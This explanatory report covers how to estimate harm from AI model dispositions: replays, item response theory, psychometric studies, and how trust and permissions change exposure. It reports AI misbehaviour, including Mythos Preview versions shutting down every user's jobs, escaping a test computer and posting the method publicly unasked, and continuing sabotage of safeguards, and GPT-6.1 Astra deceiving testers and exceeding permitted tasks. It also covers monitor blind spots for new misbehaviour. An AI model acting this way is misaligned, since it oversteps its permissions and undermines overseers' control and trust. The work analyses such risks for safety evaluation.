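Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, since the companies disagree about which content to allow. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that puts models into invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

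This agreement is surprising, because few people in WildChat were trying to get a model to deceive its overseers. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as making things up or refusing badly. In the second case, the agreement is weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

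### Long conversations and rare failures

A replay produces only the model's next reply. This limit may not matter much for common failures in chat, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments. It matters more for agents that work for hours, because a sequence of actions can lead to harm even when each action looks acceptable. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks.

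Replays are also poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky contexts and reweighting the results could help with rare failures that the openings of old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that depend on a tool that didn't exist when people wrote those openings.

The detection threshold is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new kinds, and the researchers calculate that it would have caught any occurring at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. A failure at that rate should appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 conversations. In a hypothetical product that writes 100 million replies a day, it would happen about 2,900 times a day.

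That calculation assumes that the audit catches every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for this. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behaviour. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a test of the monitor for coding agents that gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI removed each known category from the monitor's instructions in turn, to see how it would rate unfamiliar misbehaviour. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3, and OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4.

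## Estimating a disposition as a latent trait

A replay gives a model's failure rate on one set of conversations, and a standardised rate depends on the reference mix chosen. People who design exams have a similar problem, because a student's percentage depends on how hard the questions were. They assume that each student has an ability that nobody can observe directly, called a latent trait, and estimate the level that best explains the student's answers. If this worked for AI models, an analyst could estimate a model's tendency to fail from one set of contexts and use it to predict failures in another.

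### Separating the student from the exam

Item response theory is the statistical theory behind this approach. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a student answers an item (a test question) correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. These are the usual letters, and they are unrelated to the safeguards b(c) and the multiplier a(m) in earlier formulas.

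Suppose a student has θ = 1, and a is 1 for every item. On an easy item with b = −1, the chance of a correct answer is σ(2) = 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. On a hard item with b = 2, it is σ(−1), or 27%. The student would probably score much higher on an exam of easy items than on an exam of hard ones, but an analyst who knew the difficulties would estimate θ = 1 from either score.

For AI models, contexts take the place of items, and the failure rate f(m, c) is 1 − P. When failures are rare, this is approximately

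f(m, c) ≈ e^(−aθ) × e^(ab)

If a is the same everywhere, the first factor depends only on the model and the second only on the context. This is the same proportionality condition that lets an analyst treat exposure as a multiplier, and it has the same weakness. A higher θ means fewer failures in every context, but model A fails more often in medicine and model B in coding, so no two values of θ can describe them.

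### When a tendency can be too strong or too weak

Unlike more ability, more caution can make a correct answer less likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts item response theory to tendencies. One of its examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model would choose the third and an overcautious one the first. The paper puts the limits for success at −3 and +1 on a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk.

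Their formula multiplies a curve that rises at the lower limit, b_l, by one that falls at the upper limit, b_u:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

This makes a hill, with the best value of θ in the middle. A and a′ correct the hill's height. Without them, an item with limits of 0 and 1 would have a peak of only 39% (when a = 1), and that would be wrong because a narrow band shouldn't make success impossible for a model in the middle of it. Suppose a model chooses between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing more. If the blue pot has $101, even a slight preference for red causes a mistake, while if it has $200, only a strong preference does. A model with no colour preference gets both right. The corrections are

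a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

where r is half the distance between the limits. They make the peak exactly 100% and the chance of success at each limit close to 50%. For the choice of gambles, with a = 1, the chance of success is 100% at θ = −1, 90% at θ = 0, 54% at θ = 1 and 17% at θ = 2. Moving the upper limit to infinity removes the second curve and gives the ordinary formula for ability.

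In traditional item response theory, analysts estimate each question's difficulty from many people's answers, so a student's score depends partly on who else took the test. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid this by having GPT-4.1 read each question alongside a written scale from −3 to +3. Starting at 0, GPT-4.1 works down one level at a time and judges whether a model at that level would choose the unbiased option more than half the time. The lower limit is the last level at which the model would do so. GPT-4.1 then works upward in the same way to find the upper limit.

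One question offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 set the limits at −1 and +3, because a strong risk-seeker would gamble for the $515, while even the most cautious model would take the $500, which is correct. But +3 is only the end of the scale, and the formula treats it as a real limit, so it gives an extremely cautious model only about a 54% chance of taking the $500. Such a model should be nearly certain to take it.

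The last step is to find the θ that makes the model's results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose a model succeeds on an item with limits −3 and +1 and fails on one with limits −1 and +3. The probability of both results is 74% if θ = −2, 9% if θ = 0 and 2% if θ = 2, so the best estimate is about −2. A real estimate uses hundreds of items.

### Four induced tendencies

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism" (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each tendency and kept them easy so that mistakes would reflect the tendency instead of a lack of ability. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's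 outputs).

Each model answered the questions once with no system prompt and once under each of seven system prompts, which ranged from an extreme bias in one direction to an extreme bias in the other. The prompt for "strong" risk aversion, for example, told the model to choose the safer option unless the stakes were high, as when the risky option had more than twice the expected value. The correlation between the estimates of θ and the prompted bias was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, although one Nemotron model barely responded to the prompts about extraversion, with a correlation of 0.12.

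The method can therefore detect a tendency that experimenters introduce, but there is weaker evidence that it can measure a model's default tendencies. Without a system prompt, the estimate of risk aversion explained very little about which questions a model got right. For 11 of the 12 models, the measure of fit was 0.12 or lower, where 1 would be perfect. This may be partly because a nearly unbiased model makes few mistakes to explain.

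GPT-4o's θ for risk aversion also ranged from −2.2 to 2.4 depending on the system prompt, even though the weights stayed the same. A system prompt is part of the context, so these values describe the weights and the prompt together. Only the estimate without a system prompt, −1.3, comes close to describing the weights alone, but it was one of the estimates that explained almost nothing.

### Predicting results on other tasks

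Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether tendencies help predict performance elsewhere, using 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half of the questions had no answer in the passage, so a model prone to ultracrepidarianism should do badly on them. For each model, the researchers trained a statistical predictor of which questions the model would get right. One version used ratings of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge that each question demands. The other versions added the limits for one tendency or all four.

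They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages of the published results for nine models under three system prompts each:

| What the predictor uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abilities only | 0.667 |
| Abilities and ultracrepidarianism | 0.683 |
| Abilities and all four tendencies | 0.683 |

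The gain is small and comes from the one tendency the questions were chosen to involve. On six existing benchmarks, including questions from law school and civil service exams, adding tendencies improved AUROC by 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not been trained on. When it had been trained on similar questions, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. Tendencies help more with unfamiliar tasks, which is encouraging because a new deployment is also unfamiliar.

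However, none of these predictors uses θ. Each learns from a model's past results how its successes relate to the limits of the questions. The comparison shows that the limits contain useful information, but not that a θ estimated on one test gives the right failure rate on another. A direct test would combine the θ from the ultracrepidarianism questions with the limits of the 360 new questions and compare the predicted failure rate with the real one. These comparisons do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that tendencies estimated on one benchmark successfully predict behaviour on others.

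### Turning θ into expected harm

A model's θ for colour preference or risk aversion is a position on a scale, not an amount of damage. "Failure" in these tests means choosing a worse option in a quiz. To estimate harm, an analyst would first need limits for the contexts of a real deployment. If P_c(θ) is the chance of success in context c, the expected harm is

H = V × Σ_c q(c) × [1 − P_c(θ)] × (1 − b(c)) × S(c)

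where b(c) is again the chance that safeguards stop the harm. θ replaces only the failure rate, so the analyst still needs every exposure term.

Severity must also depend on the direction of the failure. Suppose an app gives investment advice, and every question has the limits −3 and +1. A model with θ = −4 and one with θ = 2 both fail 83% of the time, but the first puts clients' savings into reckless investments and the second leaves them in cash. If a reckless failure costs a client $5,000 and an overcautious one costs $200, then with 1,000 clients the first model causes about $4.1 million in damage and the second about $165,000.

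The formula also predicts rare failures poorly. The hill's peak is exactly 100%, so the formula predicts no failures for a model in the middle of the band. This hardly matters on a test of 350 questions, but if the real failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a product with 10 million conversations would have 100 failures. The ordinary curve for ability never reaches 100%, but its predictions for rare failures depend heavily on a. If θ exceeds b by 9.2, the predicted failure rate is 1 in 10,000 when a = 1, but about 1 in 63,000 when a = 1.2.

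### Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

The method also assumes that one number describes a model across contexts. The easiest way to get such a number would be to give the model a personality questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared twelve models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the "Big Five" human personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

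Training models to follow instructions made their answers about their own traits much more stable, but the answers still didn't predict behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

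This could be due to the questionnaire, since broad traits predict specific actions only weakly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the figure for humans. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour. For social bias, stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes were followed by more stereotyped answers.

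A model that can see its earlier answers may simply be staying consistent with them, so Kocielnik and colleagues also put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The link between answers and behaviour then disappeared for sycophancy but survived for social bias and honesty. The behaviour itself carried over from one conversation to another almost perfectly for social bias, partly for honesty, and not at all for sycophancy. A single number may therefore be adequate for social bias, but a sycophancy score would mean little without a description of the conversation. These correlations compare each model with itself under different settings, so they don't show whether questionnaires can rank models.

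Human trait names might also fit language models poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with five traits derived from how models behave. It compared the models' questionnaire answers with ratings that people and other models gave to 2,500 writing samples, and found that the answers matched the ratings only for verbosity.

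*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. But in situations where people disagreed about the best action, most of the models recommended the impulsive one more than half the time.

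These studies are a good reason not to estimate θ from questionnaires, but they don't refute the idea of a latent trait. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate θ from choices, and a person can have a stable tendency but describe it wrongly.

Even a stable score may not describe the model's weights. *Stable Personas* (2026) had several models play assigned characters and found that their scores barely changed between conversations, but the choice of model explained only 0.3% of the variation in self-reports and 2.6% in observers' ratings. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that models' traits depend on their input and are not fixed as people's are.

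Some evidence points to a common cause inside the model. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) identified features in a model's internal activity that correspond to each of the Big Five traits. Strengthening or weakening these features shifted the model's behaviour in the expected direction across a range of situations. However, this does not show that models differ from one another mainly in the strength of these features.

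### If-then profiles

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. *How Stable, Really?* notes that people's traits are moderately stable over long periods, but their behaviour varies a great deal between situations. A common response is to average a person's behaviour over many situations and treat the variation as error. Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that the variation is part of the personality. They describe people by "if-then" profiles, such as "if an adult warns her, then she becomes aggressive".

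Their main evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five situations: when another child teased or approached them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers measured how far each child's behaviour was above or below the average for each situation. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult warned him, but less so when another child approached him in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way.

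Subtracting the average for each situation makes this a test of the single-trait view. If a child had only a general level of aggression, any remaining pattern should be noise and should not repeat. Mischel and Shoda compared each child's pattern in two separate sets of occasions and found that the patterns did repeat, though weakly for some behaviours. The average correlations were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk.

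Item response theory also allows behaviour to vary between situations, because each item has its own difficulty or thresholds. A single θ can't represent a model with its own pattern of strong and weak points beyond what those thresholds predict. In the advice study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a model that answered 20 times chose the same action more than 90% of the time on average, even when people were evenly divided over the situation. If such a model gives impulsive advice 60% of the time overall, it must be consistently impulsive in some situations and consistently cautious in others. But models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so much of this variation between situations is common to all the models. Individual profiles can therefore explain less of it, at least in giving advice.

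Researchers could run the camp's test on AI models with few resources. They would measure several models' failure rates in many kinds of context, subtract the average for each kind of context and each model, and check whether the remaining pattern repeats with new prompts of the same kinds. If it doesn't, one number per model is enough. If it does, they should keep the table of failure rates by context, or estimate a separate θ for each group of contexts with a similar pattern.

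Mischel and Shoda accept that averages are useful, and compare them to knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles, which isn't enough to predict tomorrow's weather. An average can also hide information needed for a deployment decision, as it would if models A and B had equal overall rates on a test where 40% of the contexts are medical.

The camp study also suggests how to choose the categories. Earlier researchers had often grouped situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. Mischel and Shoda grouped them by features that mattered to the children, such as being teased, because the same feature occurs in many places and a pattern found in one place can help predict behaviour in another. "Medical" and "coding" are more like the earlier groupings by place or activity. Situations such as "the user disputes a correct answer" or "the agent has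 failed and must report it" occur in both, so they would be more useful categories for predicting what a model will do in a product that doesn't exist yet.

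## When a model's disposition changes its exposure

Standardised rates, replays and latent traits all let an analyst choose the exposure first and then estimate how often a model would fail. But after release, exposure depends partly on the model. People give wider permissions to a model they trust and riskier tasks to a capable one, and people who want help with something harmful look for a model that won't refuse. Within a conversation, a model's early replies change the context for its later ones. A model can therefore do better than its predecessor on every fixed test and still cause more damage.

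### Fewer failures and more harm

Write r for a model's failure rate and E(r) for its exposure, which now depends on r. Expected harm is

H = E(r) × r

Suppose an agent fails in 4 of every 10,000 tasks, and its users give it a million tasks a year. It fails 400 times a year. A new version fails at half the rate, and users respond by giving it three million tasks. It fails 600 times, so harm has risen by half.

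Expected harm rises whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If the failure rate halves, doubling exposure leaves expected harm unchanged, and if the rate falls by 90%, a tenfold increase in exposure does the same. Wider permissions that triple the damage from each failure raise expected harm as much as tripling the number of tasks.

A simple way to describe the response is E(r) = k × r^(−e), where k is a constant and e measures how strongly exposure reacts to the failure rate. Then H = k × r^(1 − e). Halving the failure rate has these effects:

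| e | How people respond | Exposure is multiplied by | Harm is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They change nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | They offset part of the improvement | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | They offset all of it | 2 | 1 |
| 1.58 | They more than offset it | 3 | 1.5 |

### Fixed-exposure effect and total effect

With exposure fixed at a million tasks, the new version of the agent causes 200 fewer failures than the old one, which is its fixed-exposure effect. Once people respond by giving it two million more tasks, it causes 200 more failures than the old one, which is its total effect. The two effects differ by 400 failures because the new version fails on two in every 10,000 of the extra tasks.

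A company that has a million invoices to process regardless of how well the agent performs needs the fixed-exposure effect, as does a developer who wants to know whether a change in training worked. Someone predicting how much harm will follow a release needs the total effect. The new version is better at any fixed level of exposure, but the size of its advantage varies with the number of tasks. On three million tasks, the old version would have failed 1,200 times, so the new one prevents 600 failures, compared with 200 on one million tasks.

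The total effect also depends on who would otherwise have done the extra work. Suppose the two million tasks came from a rival agent that fails 5 times in 10,000, and so would have failed on 1,000 of them. The new version's own score still rises by 200, but failures across both products fall from 1,400 to 600. If nobody would have done those tasks, the 200 extra failures are a real increase in harm. But about two million more tasks also get finished, a benefit that an expected-harm score doesn't include.

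### Trust and permissions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best public data on how much freedom people give agents. The company analysed millions of interactions, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

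Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Many seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

These figures show that exposure grows with experience, but not that good behaviour caused the growth. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been less cautious from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some of the rise may reflect users eventually changing that setting. The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. If so, exposure can rise a lot without any change to the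 model's weights.

A model's disposition can also limit its exposure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A model that asked fewer questions would work unsupervised for longer under the same permissions.

The added harm when users stop approving actions depends on how much harm their approvals were preventing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with the agent. At one point, the researchers replaced a routine approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

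On these figures, a user who switches off approvals without replacing them lets through 100% of dangerous commands instead of 86.4%, an increase of about 16%. A user who switches to auto mode lets through 11%, so the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before harm returned to its old level. Teams and enterprises that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands also rose by 25%, harm would still be about 84% lower than with manual approval.

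The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but in his post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he asks for more independent confirmation and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

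Human approval may become a weaker safeguard as an agent improves. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. If nearly every request is harmless, reviewers have little reason to read the next one carefully, so the model's good behavior lowers the safeguard term b(c). The study varied only the number of earlier requests, not how safe they were, so the link between good behavior and weaker review is an inference.

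### Capable models and riskier tasks

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to a small group of customers. Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" on nearly every dimension it could measure. It also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

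Anthropic explained this with an analogy. A seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, despite being more careful, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

It gave three reasons why a more capable model is riskier in the same way. Its mistakes can do more damage, which raises severity, S(c). Its methods are often hard for an ordinary user to follow, so casual oversight is less likely to catch a problem, which lowers b(c). And people tend to watch it less closely because they can usefully leave it alone with more powerful tools. Anthropic's own staff, for example, used Mythos Preview widely, often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models.

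Anthropic's data on agents fit the last reason. In its API traffic, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, so the share with no human involvement was about two and a half times as large on the complex tasks. Part of this gap exists because nobody can approve every step of a job with thousands of steps.

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of Mythos Preview. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Another version was supposed to break out of a sealed test computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

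Tests that isolate a model's propensities had not predicted this. On all of them, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had trouble simulating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened, in its automated audits. So the low measured failure rates may have been correct for the tested contexts but uninformative about the ones that mattered most.

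The statement is a developer's judgement about its own model, and Anthropic gave no figure for total risk. It also doesn't isolate the effect of trust. Anthropic attributes the added risk to greater capabilities and the new uses they allow, so the model might have received riskier tasks even if it had behaved no better than its predecessor. Its behaviour also wasn't better in every context. Earlier versions of the model acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when testers told them to pursue only a set goal against competitors.

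Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report, separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models", and adds that a much more capable model with the same propensities would probably be riskier. Under the formula, if the product of exposure and severity triples with each new model, the failure rate must fall by two-thirds each time to keep expected harm constant.

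### Users who look for a permissive model

Trust increases exposure when the failure rate falls, but people who want to misuse a model respond in the opposite direction. Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 harmful requests a month and comply with 20% of them. The developer of chatbot B then trains it to comply with only 2%. These invented figures show the harmful answers each chatbot gives:

| Situation | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Both |
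|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| After it, if nobody switches | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| After it, if 900 of B's requests move to A | 380 | 2 | 382 |

If most of the refused users switch, B's score improves by 99% while total harm falls by less than 5%. A's score nearly doubles, although nobody has changed A. A is ten times worse than B on the same requests, but someone comparing the two products' records would think it was 190 times worse.

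Some people would give up after a refusal, so the true total would probably be between 220 and 382, and closer to 220 if other permissive models were hard to find. A fixed set of requests gives the right answer about the models here, but it can't be used to measure how much harm B's training prevented, because that depends on where the refused users go.

### Replies that shape the conversation

A model writes about half of each conversation, so its replies become part of the context for its later turns. Suppose model C has a 1% chance of failing on each turn until it first fails in a conversation, and a 50% chance on each turn after that, perhaps because it imitates its earlier replies. Model D has a 2% chance of failing on each turn, whatever came before. On the first turn, C looks better because it fails half as often as D.

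Over a conversation of 20 turns, D fails 0.4 times on average. C has an 18% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.99^20), and when it does, the conversation contains about six failures on average. C therefore averages about 1.1 failures per conversation, 2.7 times as many as D, a difference that a single-reply replay would miss.

Results for Mythos Preview show why how often a model starts misbehaving and how often it continues need separate tests. Anthropic reports that the model took unwanted high-stakes actions on its own initiative much less often than earlier models. But when outside testers gave it a conversation that already contained replies in which it sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. If a model starts half as often but continues twice as often, it continues in the same number of conversations.

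To account for how a model's disposition changes its exposure, a tester can fix the user's goal, the tools and the first message, then let each model's replies determine the rest of the conversation, with another model playing the user. Any later failures then count against the model whose replies led to them. This seems fair because copies of the same model would tend to take the conversation in the same direction. Wider permissions are different because somebody outside the model decides whether to grant them.

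### Seat belts and careful driving

Economists have argued for half a century about a similar response to safer cars. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that people drove less carefully once safety devices protected them. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding that the American safety rules of 1966 led to more accidents, but that these tended to be less harmful, so the number of drivers killed stayed about the same. This is the case e = 1, in which people offset the whole improvement.

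Behaviour has to change a lot to offset a safety gain completely. Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. To cancel that benefit, belt wearers would need to have 1.7 to 2 times as many accidents of the same severity.

Later studies mostly found much less offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the safety devices' protective effect appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

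*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, by Cohen and Einav, uses data on American states from 1983 to 1997 to separate the direct protection belts give from any harm they cause by making drivers less careful. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist, so if more of them die when belt use rises, drivers have probably become less careful. Cohen and Einav found that higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on these other deaths. Some earlier studies had found that careless driving offset the benefit of belts. Cohen and Einav suggest this is because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts cause no accidents.

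Still, Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Peltzman now calls his original study "primitive" but stands by the idea, and says the remaining dispute is about the size of the response.

The evidence from cars is a reason not to assume that people will offset every improvement in an AI model, but it isn't strong evidence that their response will be small. A single upgrade often makes an AI model both more reliable and more capable, whereas a seat belt doesn't make a car faster or let it reach new places. Drivers who become careless also risk their own lives, while a company that gives an agent wider permissions may put mostly its customers at risk.

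Cohen and Einav's use of pedestrians would work well for AI models. Suppose a new model deletes files by mistake half as often as the old one but is just as likely to leak data given the same access. If data leaks per user rise after people switch to the new model, users have probably given it more access or more work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to release

Bad behaviour can also reduce a model's exposure almost to nothing. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used outside tools when this was unsafe. The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult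 work, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

A score based on harm to the public would rate this model near zero. Suppose, with invented rates, that it fails in 6 of every 10,000 tasks and a released model fails in 2. If the public gives the released model 100 million tasks, it fails 20,000 times, while the shelved model has no public failures. The worse model gets the better score because OpenAI judged it too unsafe to release.

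Total harm can still inform release decisions if the developer forecasts it for each option. GPT-6.1 Astra's total was zero because OpenAI held the model back, so that figure doesn't predict the harm from releasing it. If Astra would have taken over the same 100 million tasks, releasing it would have meant 60,000 failures instead of 20,000.

The argument for scoring total harm is that a release changes exposure as well as the model, and a lower failure rate per task doesn't help the people who are harmed. Fixed-exposure tests would have supported holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and giving Mythos Preview at least as much freedom as Opus 4.6, but they would not have accounted for the riskier work people were likely to give Mythos Preview.

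One objection is that this standard could block improvements. A regulator looking only at totals might reject the new agent in the opening example because it would cause 600 failures instead of 400. But the developer can choose the conditions of release. The new agent does less harm than the old one if users give it fewer than two million tasks, and a limit of 1.5 million would reduce failures to 300. Restricting its permissions could have a similar effect. Anthropic urged Mythos Preview customers not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

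To forecast total harm, a developer has to predict how people will respond, and that prediction is much less certain than a failure rate measured in a test. The developer can allow for this by starting with narrow access and measuring how quickly users widen it. The comparison should also include work that would otherwise go to a worse model, and the benefits of the extra work, since a rise in harm alone doesn't show that a release is a mistake.

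A shelved model can still harm people who have no way to use it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal exercise that summer. A forecast for holding a model back therefore has to include its use inside the company. When Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.
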